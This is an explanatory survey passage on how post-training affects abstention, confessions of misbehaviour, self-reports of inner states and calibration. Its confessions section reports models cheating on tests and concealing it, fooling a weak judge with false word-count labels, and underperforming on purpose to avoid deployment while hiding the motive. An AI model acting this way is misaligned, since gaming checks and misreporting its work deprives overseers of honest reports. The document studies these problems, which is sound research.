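These scores show that the behavior is often missing, but not that training removed it. A model may never have learned to question a problem, since few textbooks contain broken ones. Researchers have to test the same model before and after training to find out what training does.

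#### Before and after reinforcement learning

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also gave it less often after training.

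The ordinary training set was meant to contain only solvable problems, so the grader was right not to reward refusals. The models learned from these correct grades not to refuse, even when a question had no answer. Checking the answer key more carefully would not have prevented this, but adding problems for which refusal is correct did help.

| Model | Refused unanswerable problems, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems in training | AMC 2023 accuracy, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems in training |
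|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

The method's worst results are in the AMC columns. On MATH-500, three of the four models lost no accuracy. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that training on problems with missing premises slightly improved results on Omni-MATH at several levels of difficulty, so a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable.

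The remedy can also make the grader reject correct answers. Song and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn solvable problems into unsolvable ones, and about 13% of the changes in a sample they checked had failed. Some of the altered problems can still be solved, but the grader gives no reward for solving them. In one published example, the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15, and the question is "What is the previous angle?" It would be reasonable to read this as the angle just mentioned, but a model that answered 22.5 degrees would get no reward.

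*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared how often the published versions of Tülu 3 from each stage of post-training held back from a definite answer when they should have. Fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences helped with most kinds of unanswerable question, but the final RLVR stage then made the model worse at this. For questions that lacked necessary context, however, the sharpest drop came during fine-tuning on examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included few such questions.

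The larger result, an average drop of 24% in abstention among reasoning models, is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. The two models behind it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions, and may have copied that model's habit of always answering. The judge used to classify whether a response abstained was also only 88% accurate on a human-labeled sample.

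#### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Models often recognize that a question is unanswerable and then answer it anyway. Li and Gu gave Qwen3-4B 404 unanswerable questions, and in nearly four out of five cases the model identified what was wrong in its written reasoning. In 42.7% of those cases, it still made up an answer. On these figures, roughly six in ten of its failures came after it had correctly identified the problem.

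Ten training updates on the payphone problem alone reduced the rate at which the model overrode its own diagnosis from 42.7% to 4.5%. The updates trained the model to match a teacher, which was a frozen copy of the same model with an added instruction to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain if it wasn't. At each step, the model wrote 32 responses without the instruction, and the update moved its word-by-word probabilities toward the teacher's.

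As a control, Li and Gu repeated the training with the missing rate put back into the problem, and the improvement disappeared. They also trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activations to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The classifier worked almost equally well before and after the updates, which suggests that the model could already detect missing information and mostly learned to act on it. Li and Gu attribute its earlier failure to do so to training that rewarded final answers. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test a version of Qwen3 from before that training.

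After the updates, the model refused 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Other methods have done much more damage. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports on a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain, which correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the tuned model declined. Part of this reflects different standards, since the tuned model was trained to abstain whenever the supplied documents lacked the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

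A developer can check a model's report of a missing premise by supplying the premise. If the model then solves the problem, it probably found a real gap, and if it still objects, it may just be reluctant to answer. The developer can also check whether the model correctly explains why the question is unanswerable, which *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) scores separately. A grader that looks only for "I don't know" can't assess the explanation, and it may reject a precise diagnosis that doesn't contain the phrase.

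### Admitting a mistake

Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A judge reading the model's answer will probably lower the score if the model admits this, but may not notice if it doesn't. Training therefore rewards the model for staying silent, even though the developer would much rather know about the cheating.

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to separate the two incentives with a method they call confessions. As *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains, the model first answers as usual. A system message then asks it to report which instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can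 keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22% if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

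#### Why honesty might win

A confession judge can be fooled like any other grader, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the judge's reward. If $h$ is the chance that a false confession fools the judge and $q$ is the chance that the judge accepts a true one, an honest confession is more likely to be rewarded whenever $q > h$. A model that has cheated deliberately can point to the line of code where it did so, which makes $q$ high.

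OpenAI trained a model with a deliberately weak judge that graded both its answers and its confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these violations, yet the model's rate of confessing when it had broken the rules rose to nearly 100%.

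This result is encouraging, but word counts are easy to confirm once someone points out the error. A true confession about something subtle, such as an invalid step in an unfamiliar proof, probably has a lower $q$. If the judge rejects it, training discourages a correct report. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't make a model report a mistake it hasn't detected.

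In the follow-up analysis, Barak and colleagues found that training helped mostly when the model had misbehaved. The model became more likely to state plainly that it had broken a rule, where before it might have said it was unsure. When it had behaved well, it rarely confessed to anything even before training. Confessions got worse on one test, where the model had a reason to answer badly on purpose because scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. In most of the new failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, though a developer would most want to know the motive.

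The evidence that ordinary training suppresses admissions is mostly indirect. OpenAI saw models confess to misbehavior they had hidden in their main answers, so the models were able to report it. This doesn't show that earlier versions of the same models would have volunteered it.

#### False confessions

A model can also confess to something it hasn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ordinary models about traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

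The test counts all of these as false confessions because nobody had trained the traits into Llama. But language models can invent citations without special training, so some of Llama's admissions about citations may have been accurate. Developers would have to check the citations it produces to find out. They can check most confessions about a task by rerunning the tests, counting the words or reading the log of the model's actions.

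Training a model to confess could also affect its ordinary work, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that stay switched off while the model works. Developers can then make the reporter as cautious as they like without changing the model's answers.

### Facts newer than the grader

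A judge model's knowledge stops at some date, unless it can search the web or read a newer document. If a developer uses an old judge to train a model whose training data is more recent, the judge may classify a true statement about a recent event as a fabrication. It can't easily distinguish the two because neither matches anything it has learned.

Suppose a medical guideline has changed, and six of a model's eight answers follow the old version and two follow the new one. If the judge grades by the old version, GRPO gives each outdated answer an advantage of +0.58 and each current one −1.73. The model had started to learn the new guideline from its data, and training pushes it back toward the old one.

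The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a judge prefers an answer based on the World Health Organization's 2020 guidance to one based on the updated guidance. The example is hypothetical, and published measurements of how often this happens in training are hard to find. The closest evidence is from the tests in which judge models often ignored a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned, so giving an old judge a current document may not be enough to correct its preference.

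Benchmark labels can also become outdated. Kirichenko and colleagues label some questions about current events unanswerable because the correct answers have changed since the models' training data ended. This is fair to the models they tested, but a newer model might know the current answer. Its correct response would then count as a failure to abstain under the old label.

These errors are among the easiest to check, because a person can look up the date and the source. A developer could record when each judge's knowledge ends and have someone review any rejected answer that depends on a later event. Trusting the newer model without this review would be a mistake, because models invent recent events and a judge with older knowledge can't tell which ones are real.

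### Reports about internal states

When a language model says that it is anxious or that it notices an odd thought, the obvious explanation is that it is imitating people. Its training data contains many descriptions of people's feelings, so it can produce similar ones without having anything to report. A developer may reasonably treat such reports as errors that mislead users. But models may also have partial access to some of their internal states, and a few of these reports may be accurate even if the same model produces others by imitation.

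#### What training changes

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced these statements through the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers published the result of each stage. The table shows how often the model claimed or denied having an inner life when asked directly.

| Stage | Claimed an inner life | Denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 25.2% | 44.0% |
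| After training on preferences | 12.4% | 61.2% |
| Final model | 8.0% | 58.8% |

Training clearly suppressed the claims, and about half of the original rate disappeared at the stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Šekrst also traced the language of denial to the model's fine-tuning examples, where the phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with about 0.28 in a collection similar to its pretraining data.

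But there is little reason to think the lost claims were true reports. The base model rarely wrote as an AI, and when it did, it was usually continuing a story about a chatbot. Much of its other first-person text was in the voice of a person.

The final model's denials are no more reliable. It said no in 23 of 25 samples when asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. It described a human's day in 24 of 25 samples when asked for a diary entry as itself. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim, since neither depends on the state it describes. This conclusion is convincing for OLMo 2 1B, but larger models may be different.

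In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked each of 115 models for a writing prompt it would enjoy, and later asked it to describe its experience while responding to that prompt. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience in 18.0%. DeTure writes of a consensus among major AI companies that models should deny having experiences, but 84 of the 115 models denied preferences or experience in no more than a quarter of conversations at either stage. The questions may have encouraged some models to play along, because the introduction to the second part cited research on introspection.

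DeTure argues that a model trained to deny its own states can't be trusted to report on anything else about itself. The study doesn't test this claim, and it doesn't include versions of the models from before the training DeTure blames. It also treats a model's choice of writing prompt as a sign of a preference, though the model might choose one just because the user asked.

Reports about behavior are easier to check, because researchers can count what a model does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.04 between models' direct descriptions of their own conduct and what they did. The models also understated their harmful behavior. Asking them what AI assistants in general would do predicted their behavior better, with a correlation of 0.16. This fits the imitation reading, since the models' answers seem to draw on common beliefs about AI rather than self-knowledge.

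#### The dispute over deception features

Berg and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own activity. The models then described experiences. In control conditions they nearly always denied having any, even when primed with ideas about consciousness.

Berg and colleagues also changed internal features associated with deception and role-play. According to Šekrst, suppressing these features made claims of experience almost universal, and strengthening them brought back the denials. If the claims were an act, one would expect suppressing the features to make them less common, so this result could mean that the denials are the act instead.

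Šekrst offers a simpler explanation. A model that copies human self-description from its training data may not represent the copying as role-play, so its claims could be false without involving the deception features. Berg and colleagues say their results aren't direct evidence of consciousness. Šekrst also discusses work by Kim and colleagues, who found that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to animals and natural objects as well as to themselves. If so, the training suppresses talk of minds in general, whether or not a particular statement is true.

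#### Planting a state and asking about it

Nobody can check whether a model is conscious, but researchers can change something specific inside it and see whether its report changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the activity pattern associated with a concept to a model's internal activations. Lindsey told the model beforehand that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything.

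Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported detecting an injected thought and correctly identified it, for example as related to text in capital letters. It did this before the injection had affected its writing, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Other models also did this, but less often. Lindsey cautions that the models may have made up the rest of what they said about the experience.

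An injection could also make a model more likely to say yes to strange questions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested this by asking models under injection whether they had hands or could see the user's face. Injection increased false claims, and the share of yes answers reached 12% to 16% on one set of absurd questions. The models were still more willing to report an injected thought than an impossible bodily experience. The paper takes this as a sign of real introspective access, but the models might also have agreed more readily because the claim sounded more plausible. Trials without an injection are a better test, because a model that is only agreeing with a plausible claim should report injected thoughts in those trials too.

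Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, come closest to showing that a true report can be suppressed inside a model. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which by default denied that anything had happened. Yet predictions read from the model's intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

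False alarms did not rise by a similar amount, as they should have if the document had only made the model more agreeable. The model's denials were therefore often wrong about something researchers could check. It is still unknown whether post-training caused the denials, because finding out would require running the same test on the base model. Detecting an injected concept is also very different from having feelings, so success on this test is little evidence of whether a report of anxiety is true.

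Trained denial can hide this ability from researchers too. A model that has learned to say it has no thoughts and therefore can't detect injected ones will fail the test, whatever happens in its intermediate layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a reply of this kind as an example in its grading instructions.

#### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. In it, Anthropic says it wants to avoid Claude systematically suppressing or masking internal states, including negative ones. Šekrst notes that Anthropic also expresses uncertainty about whether Claude is conscious and asks the model to express the same uncertainty, neither claiming nor denying consciousness.

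This is a sensible position for a developer that can't tell which reports are true, but it is hard to put into practice. Raters and judge models see only the text, so they can't tell whether a model is masking a state or doesn't have one. Šekrst points out that uncertainty can also be a trained response. A model that learns to sound unsure will do so whether or not it has a state to report. Researchers could test for this by injecting a known state into a model trained on the constitution and checking whether its answer to the same question changes.

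## How training damages calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right. This makes its stated confidence easy to check, unlike a report of anxiety.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

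$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. The table gives an example with 20 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
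| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30 points |

Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. The model got 11 of 20 answers right, so if it had given 55% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence wouldn't have helped anyone tell which answers to trust. A second measure, AUROC, captures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model in the table scores 0.75. With 55% confidence for every answer, it would score 0.5, the same as chance.

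Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways, and the results can differ for the same answer. They can read it from the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. They can ask the model to state a percentage or a phrase like "fairly sure". Or they can sample many answers and count how many agree, so 14 matching answers out of 16 mean a confidence of about 88%.

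### Before and after post-training

The best-known example is in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched it less well after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's plots for both versions of the model.

More recent open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Average ECE rose from 0.06 in the base versions to 0.22 in the tuned ones, while accuracy improved for every model. The size of the increase in ECE varied a good deal between models.

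| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Most of the increase came from the training itself. Putting the questions in the chat format that tuned models normally use added only about three of the 16 points.

This comparison treats post-training as a single step. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined the stages separately in four open training recipes. The models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after fine-tuning on examples. Preference training therefore seems to add overconfidence, at least in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

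The evidence on RLVR is more mixed. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an already post-trained Qwen3-8B on math problems. They conclude that RLVR severely damages calibration, but not all of their averages over five benchmarks support this.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
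| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence, largely because the model became more accurate while remaining very confident. Ma and colleagues rely instead on a measure that counts only groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. The printed formula can't give a value above the ECE, yet many of the published values are higher, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged over only the overconfident groups.

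The token probabilities have a similar problem. The paper defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in a response. At 99.9% per token, a 1,000-token response would have a confidence of 37%, so the reported averages of 88% before training and 98% after it are more likely per-token averages. Such an average is high for almost any fluent text. The clearest damage is the fall in AUROC for both kinds of confidence. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

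*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples and with distillation, in which a model learns from another model. The model trained by reinforcement learning was poor at predicting whether it would succeed before it reasoned about a question. After it finished a solution, however, its confidence was the best indicator of the three of whether the solution was reliable. Distillation had roughly the opposite effect. Whether a study finds that reinforcement learning leaves confidence useful could therefore depend on when it measures confidence.

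Some departure from the base model's calibration is also desirable. If the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday, a base model that imitates the text well will still produce a date, usually a wrong one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that avoids such errors has to be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. That kind of calibration is different from the kind in the table. A model can decline to guess birthdays and still be right about 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure.

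### Confident wording and concentrated answers

Reward models are one source of overconfidence. According to a summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2024) found that reward models often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not those responses are correct.

Suppose a model uses confident wording for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the reward model gives confident wording an extra 0.2 in both cases. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL optimum multiplies the odds of confident wording by about 7.4. The model then sounds confident in 97% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones. If half its answers are right, a confident answer used to have a 67% chance of being right, and now has a 54% chance. No answer has changed, but its wording is a much weaker clue. (Typicality bias could have a similar effect, if confident phrasing is also the more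 familiar phrasing.)

Training can also concentrate a model's probability on one of two right answers, because it reinforces the more common one more often. Ma and colleagues go too far in claiming to prove that every optimal model does this when the training objective has no term favoring variety. A model that gives a mixture of correct answers earns just as much reward.

A model can be certain of right answers to training questions without fault, but it is miscalibrated if it is equally certain of wrong answers to new ones. Ma and colleagues argue that this should happen because a small change in the question barely changes the model's probabilities but can change the right answer. Repeated sampling won't expose the mistake, because 16 samples would all agree, just as they would if the answer were right. Majority-vote training is an extreme case, since it rewards the model for giving its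 most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

### Why guessing pays

Pass-or-fail grading never rewards a model for admitting doubt. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. A guess then earns, on average,

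$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, could give any credit for "I don't know". In a later paper, they point out that developers use such scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms, so a habit of guessing can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often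 declined to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) goes further, attributing the loss of calibration to developers optimizing accuracy and generally not measuring calibration.

The same incentive works more directly when the score is a training reward. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times. It gets the answer right once by luck, admits twice that it doesn't know, and gets the answer wrong five times.

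| Response | Number | GRPO advantage, no penalty | GRPO advantage, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +2.65 | +1.68 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.38 | +1.07 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.38 | −0.76 |

Without the penalty, the update discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as it discourages a wrong answer. With the penalty, it encourages the admission.

Penalties for wrong answers make false rejections more harmful, though. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has only a 72% chance of being accepted. That is below a threshold of $t = 0.75$, so the model would score better by saying nothing. The model would learn to withhold the kinds of answers that the grader often rejects, which would affect unusual answers most.

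### Do models respond to the stakes?

The 2026 paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated penalties for wrong answers. All four models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

To reduce errors, Kalai and colleagues also tried having the model answer twice and decline if the answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging it by accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the method raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. When the instructions said never to decline, the model used the second answer to pick the better of the two, and accuracy rose slightly, to 73%.

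Moon's experiments show that models can decline more often without responding to the stakes. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a stated threshold of 0.75, then added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

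Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so greater ability may help, but stating a scoring rule in a benchmark doesn't teach a model to use it.

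Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Their scoring also doesn't account for an answer like "I would guess 1957", which is often more useful than a bare date or a refusal.

A further problem with changing the rewards is that a reward model has to recognize when declining is right. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models had to choose the better of two responses to a question with supporting documents. Most were only slightly better than chance overall, and they did worse on refusals than on conciseness. Training one of them, Ministral-8B, on pairs of better and worse responses improved its choices, with the largest gain in recognizing when to refuse.

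Franzone and colleagues also built a test of legal questions, some of which came without the passage needed to answer them. Balancing response lengths in the training data substantially improved results, which suggests that the models had been relying partly on length. The test covers only missing evidence, so a reward model that learns to accept that an answer is missing from the documents may still penalize a model for being unsure about a fact or a proof.

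### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can ask the model to state a confidence $c$ with each answer and subtract $(c-r)^2$ from the reward $r$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This penalty, the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model minimizes its average penalty by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%. If the model correctly states the probability $p$ that its answer is right, its average reward is $p^2$, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

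Damani and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called RLCR, in 2025. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on small Qwen and Gemma models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while two schemes based on the Brier score gave good calibration.

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but reduced accuracy somewhat, and they offer a proof that the two goals conflict. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and its confidence averages 80% on the right answers and 60% on the wrong ones. Its overall confidence is then 70%, 20 points above its accuracy. Training can reduce its overall confidence by making confident answers rarer, but those answers are right more often, so accuracy falls too.

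The proof assumes that accuracy stays fixed as calibration improves, but training changes accuracy too. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while average confidence rises only from 70% to 72%, the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12. Learning to answer correctly can therefore improve calibration, as it did by the ECE measure when Ma and colleagues used plain GRPO. The conflict arises when the penalty for overconfidence changes which answers the model writes, but not when it only lowers the confidence the model states.

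Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, works this way. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness trains only the text before the marker, and the reward for calibration trains only the text after it. OpenAI's method for confessions similarly scores the answer and the confession separately. In DCPO, the target for the confidence is a weighted average of whether that answer was right and the accuracy of the whole group of answers. If six of eight answers are right and the weights are equal, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one.

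| Method, with stated confidence | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

In this comparison, RLCR's accuracy is less than one point below GRPO's. The gap is about four points if GRPO's accuracy is measured without asking the model to state a confidence, which gives 60.4%. On AIME 2024 alone, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, a difference of about two problems out of 30.

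DCPO gets better results on both measures, but its reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. In the example with six right answers, a model that couldn't tell which ones were right would earn the most reward by always stating 87.5%, when the accurate figure is 75%.

These methods need the model to vary its stated confidence. If it says "95%" every time, no sample contains a "60%" for training to reward, just as GRPO can't reward a correct answer that is never sampled. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that repeating the same confidence limits later training. The paper first fine-tunes the model to state a wide range of well-calibrated confidences, and reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks.

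All of these rewards calibrate the model's confidence to its grader's verdicts. If the grader always rejects a certain form of correct answer, the Brier penalty is smallest when the model states 0% confidence in it. The model would then report that its unusual answer is almost certainly wrong, which would seem to support the grader's mistaken verdict.

#### Adjusting confidence afterward

The easiest remedy is to rescale the model's confidence without retraining it. Dividing the log-probabilities by a number above 1, called the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme. If two possible answers have probabilities of 95% and 5%, a temperature of 2 lowers the 95% to 81%. Moon cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature.

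Rescaling can't restore a distinction that training has removed. If a right answer and a wrong one both have 95% confidence, rescaling lowers both to 81%. Ma and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to estimate confidence from the GRPO model's token statistics, but the classifier's average AUROC was only 0.575. Adjustments also may not transfer to new data. Moon fitted an adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with a threshold of 0.75, and it did worse than telling the model that it could abstain.

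Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than in the same answer from a user, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how confidence was measured. Showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking how likely it was to be right, reduced expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points. But they asked about all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and any method that lowered confidence overall would have helped. The benefit may be smaller for the answers a model would choose itself.

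### Which surprising answers deserve a second look

Suppose 20 of 100 rejected answers are correct, and a developer has time to read only 20. A random 20 would include about 4 correct answers. But suppose the model had high confidence in 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Half of the 32 high-confidence answers would then be correct, so 20 of those would include about 10 correct ones.

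The second case corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80, about what Ma and colleagues measured for token probabilities before GRPO. After GRPO, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53. At that level, the developer would find four or five correct answers, barely more than by choosing at random. These estimates assume that confidence predicts correctness as well for rejected answers as for answers in general, which may be optimistic if the rejected ones are harder to judge.

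A developer who discards the answers that a model was unlikely to write may also discard valid ones. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank valid continuations above invalid ones (order calibration) and whether they spread probability fairly among the valid ones (shape calibration). They say that neither is directly related to calibration of confidence. Both affect how easily a developer can find a rare valid answer.

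They examined 14 models and found problems with both. When a story began with "In", one model's 508th-ranked choice of next token led to a muddled sentence, but its 10,002nd, "Eco-Station", led to a story that a judge model gave full marks. When asked to name a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the valid choices first, but models doing this task gave a few states far more probability than the rest.

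Sampling at a higher temperature makes rare valid answers more common, but it also produces many invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where nearly all output has to be valid, variety falls by at least about half at each point where the text could validly continue in more than one way. After ten such points, the model effectively covers at most about 0.1% of the valid outputs. The paper doesn't establish which stage of training causes the problem.

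On one coding task from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, a model's working and broken programs were mixed together throughout a list sorted by probability. A developer who kept only the most probable programs would have thrown away working ones and kept some that failed.

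## How to tell a real error from an unexpected correct answer

No developer can have experts read every rejected answer, so it makes sense to run quick checks on all of them and save slower checks for a few. The model's own confidence can help developers choose which answers to read, but training often makes that confidence uninformative. Other models' results and several people's judgments can be better evidence.

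### Screening many questions cheaply

The easiest method is to flag tasks that no strong model passes. It requires only the scores, but it can't separate broken tasks from very hard ones. For example, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved math problems on which four of five models scored zero, as expected for problems that hard.

A filter that also reads the instructions, the tests and the failed attempts is more precise. When OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro, its agent review judged 70% of the flagged tasks broken, and its engineers judged 87% broken.

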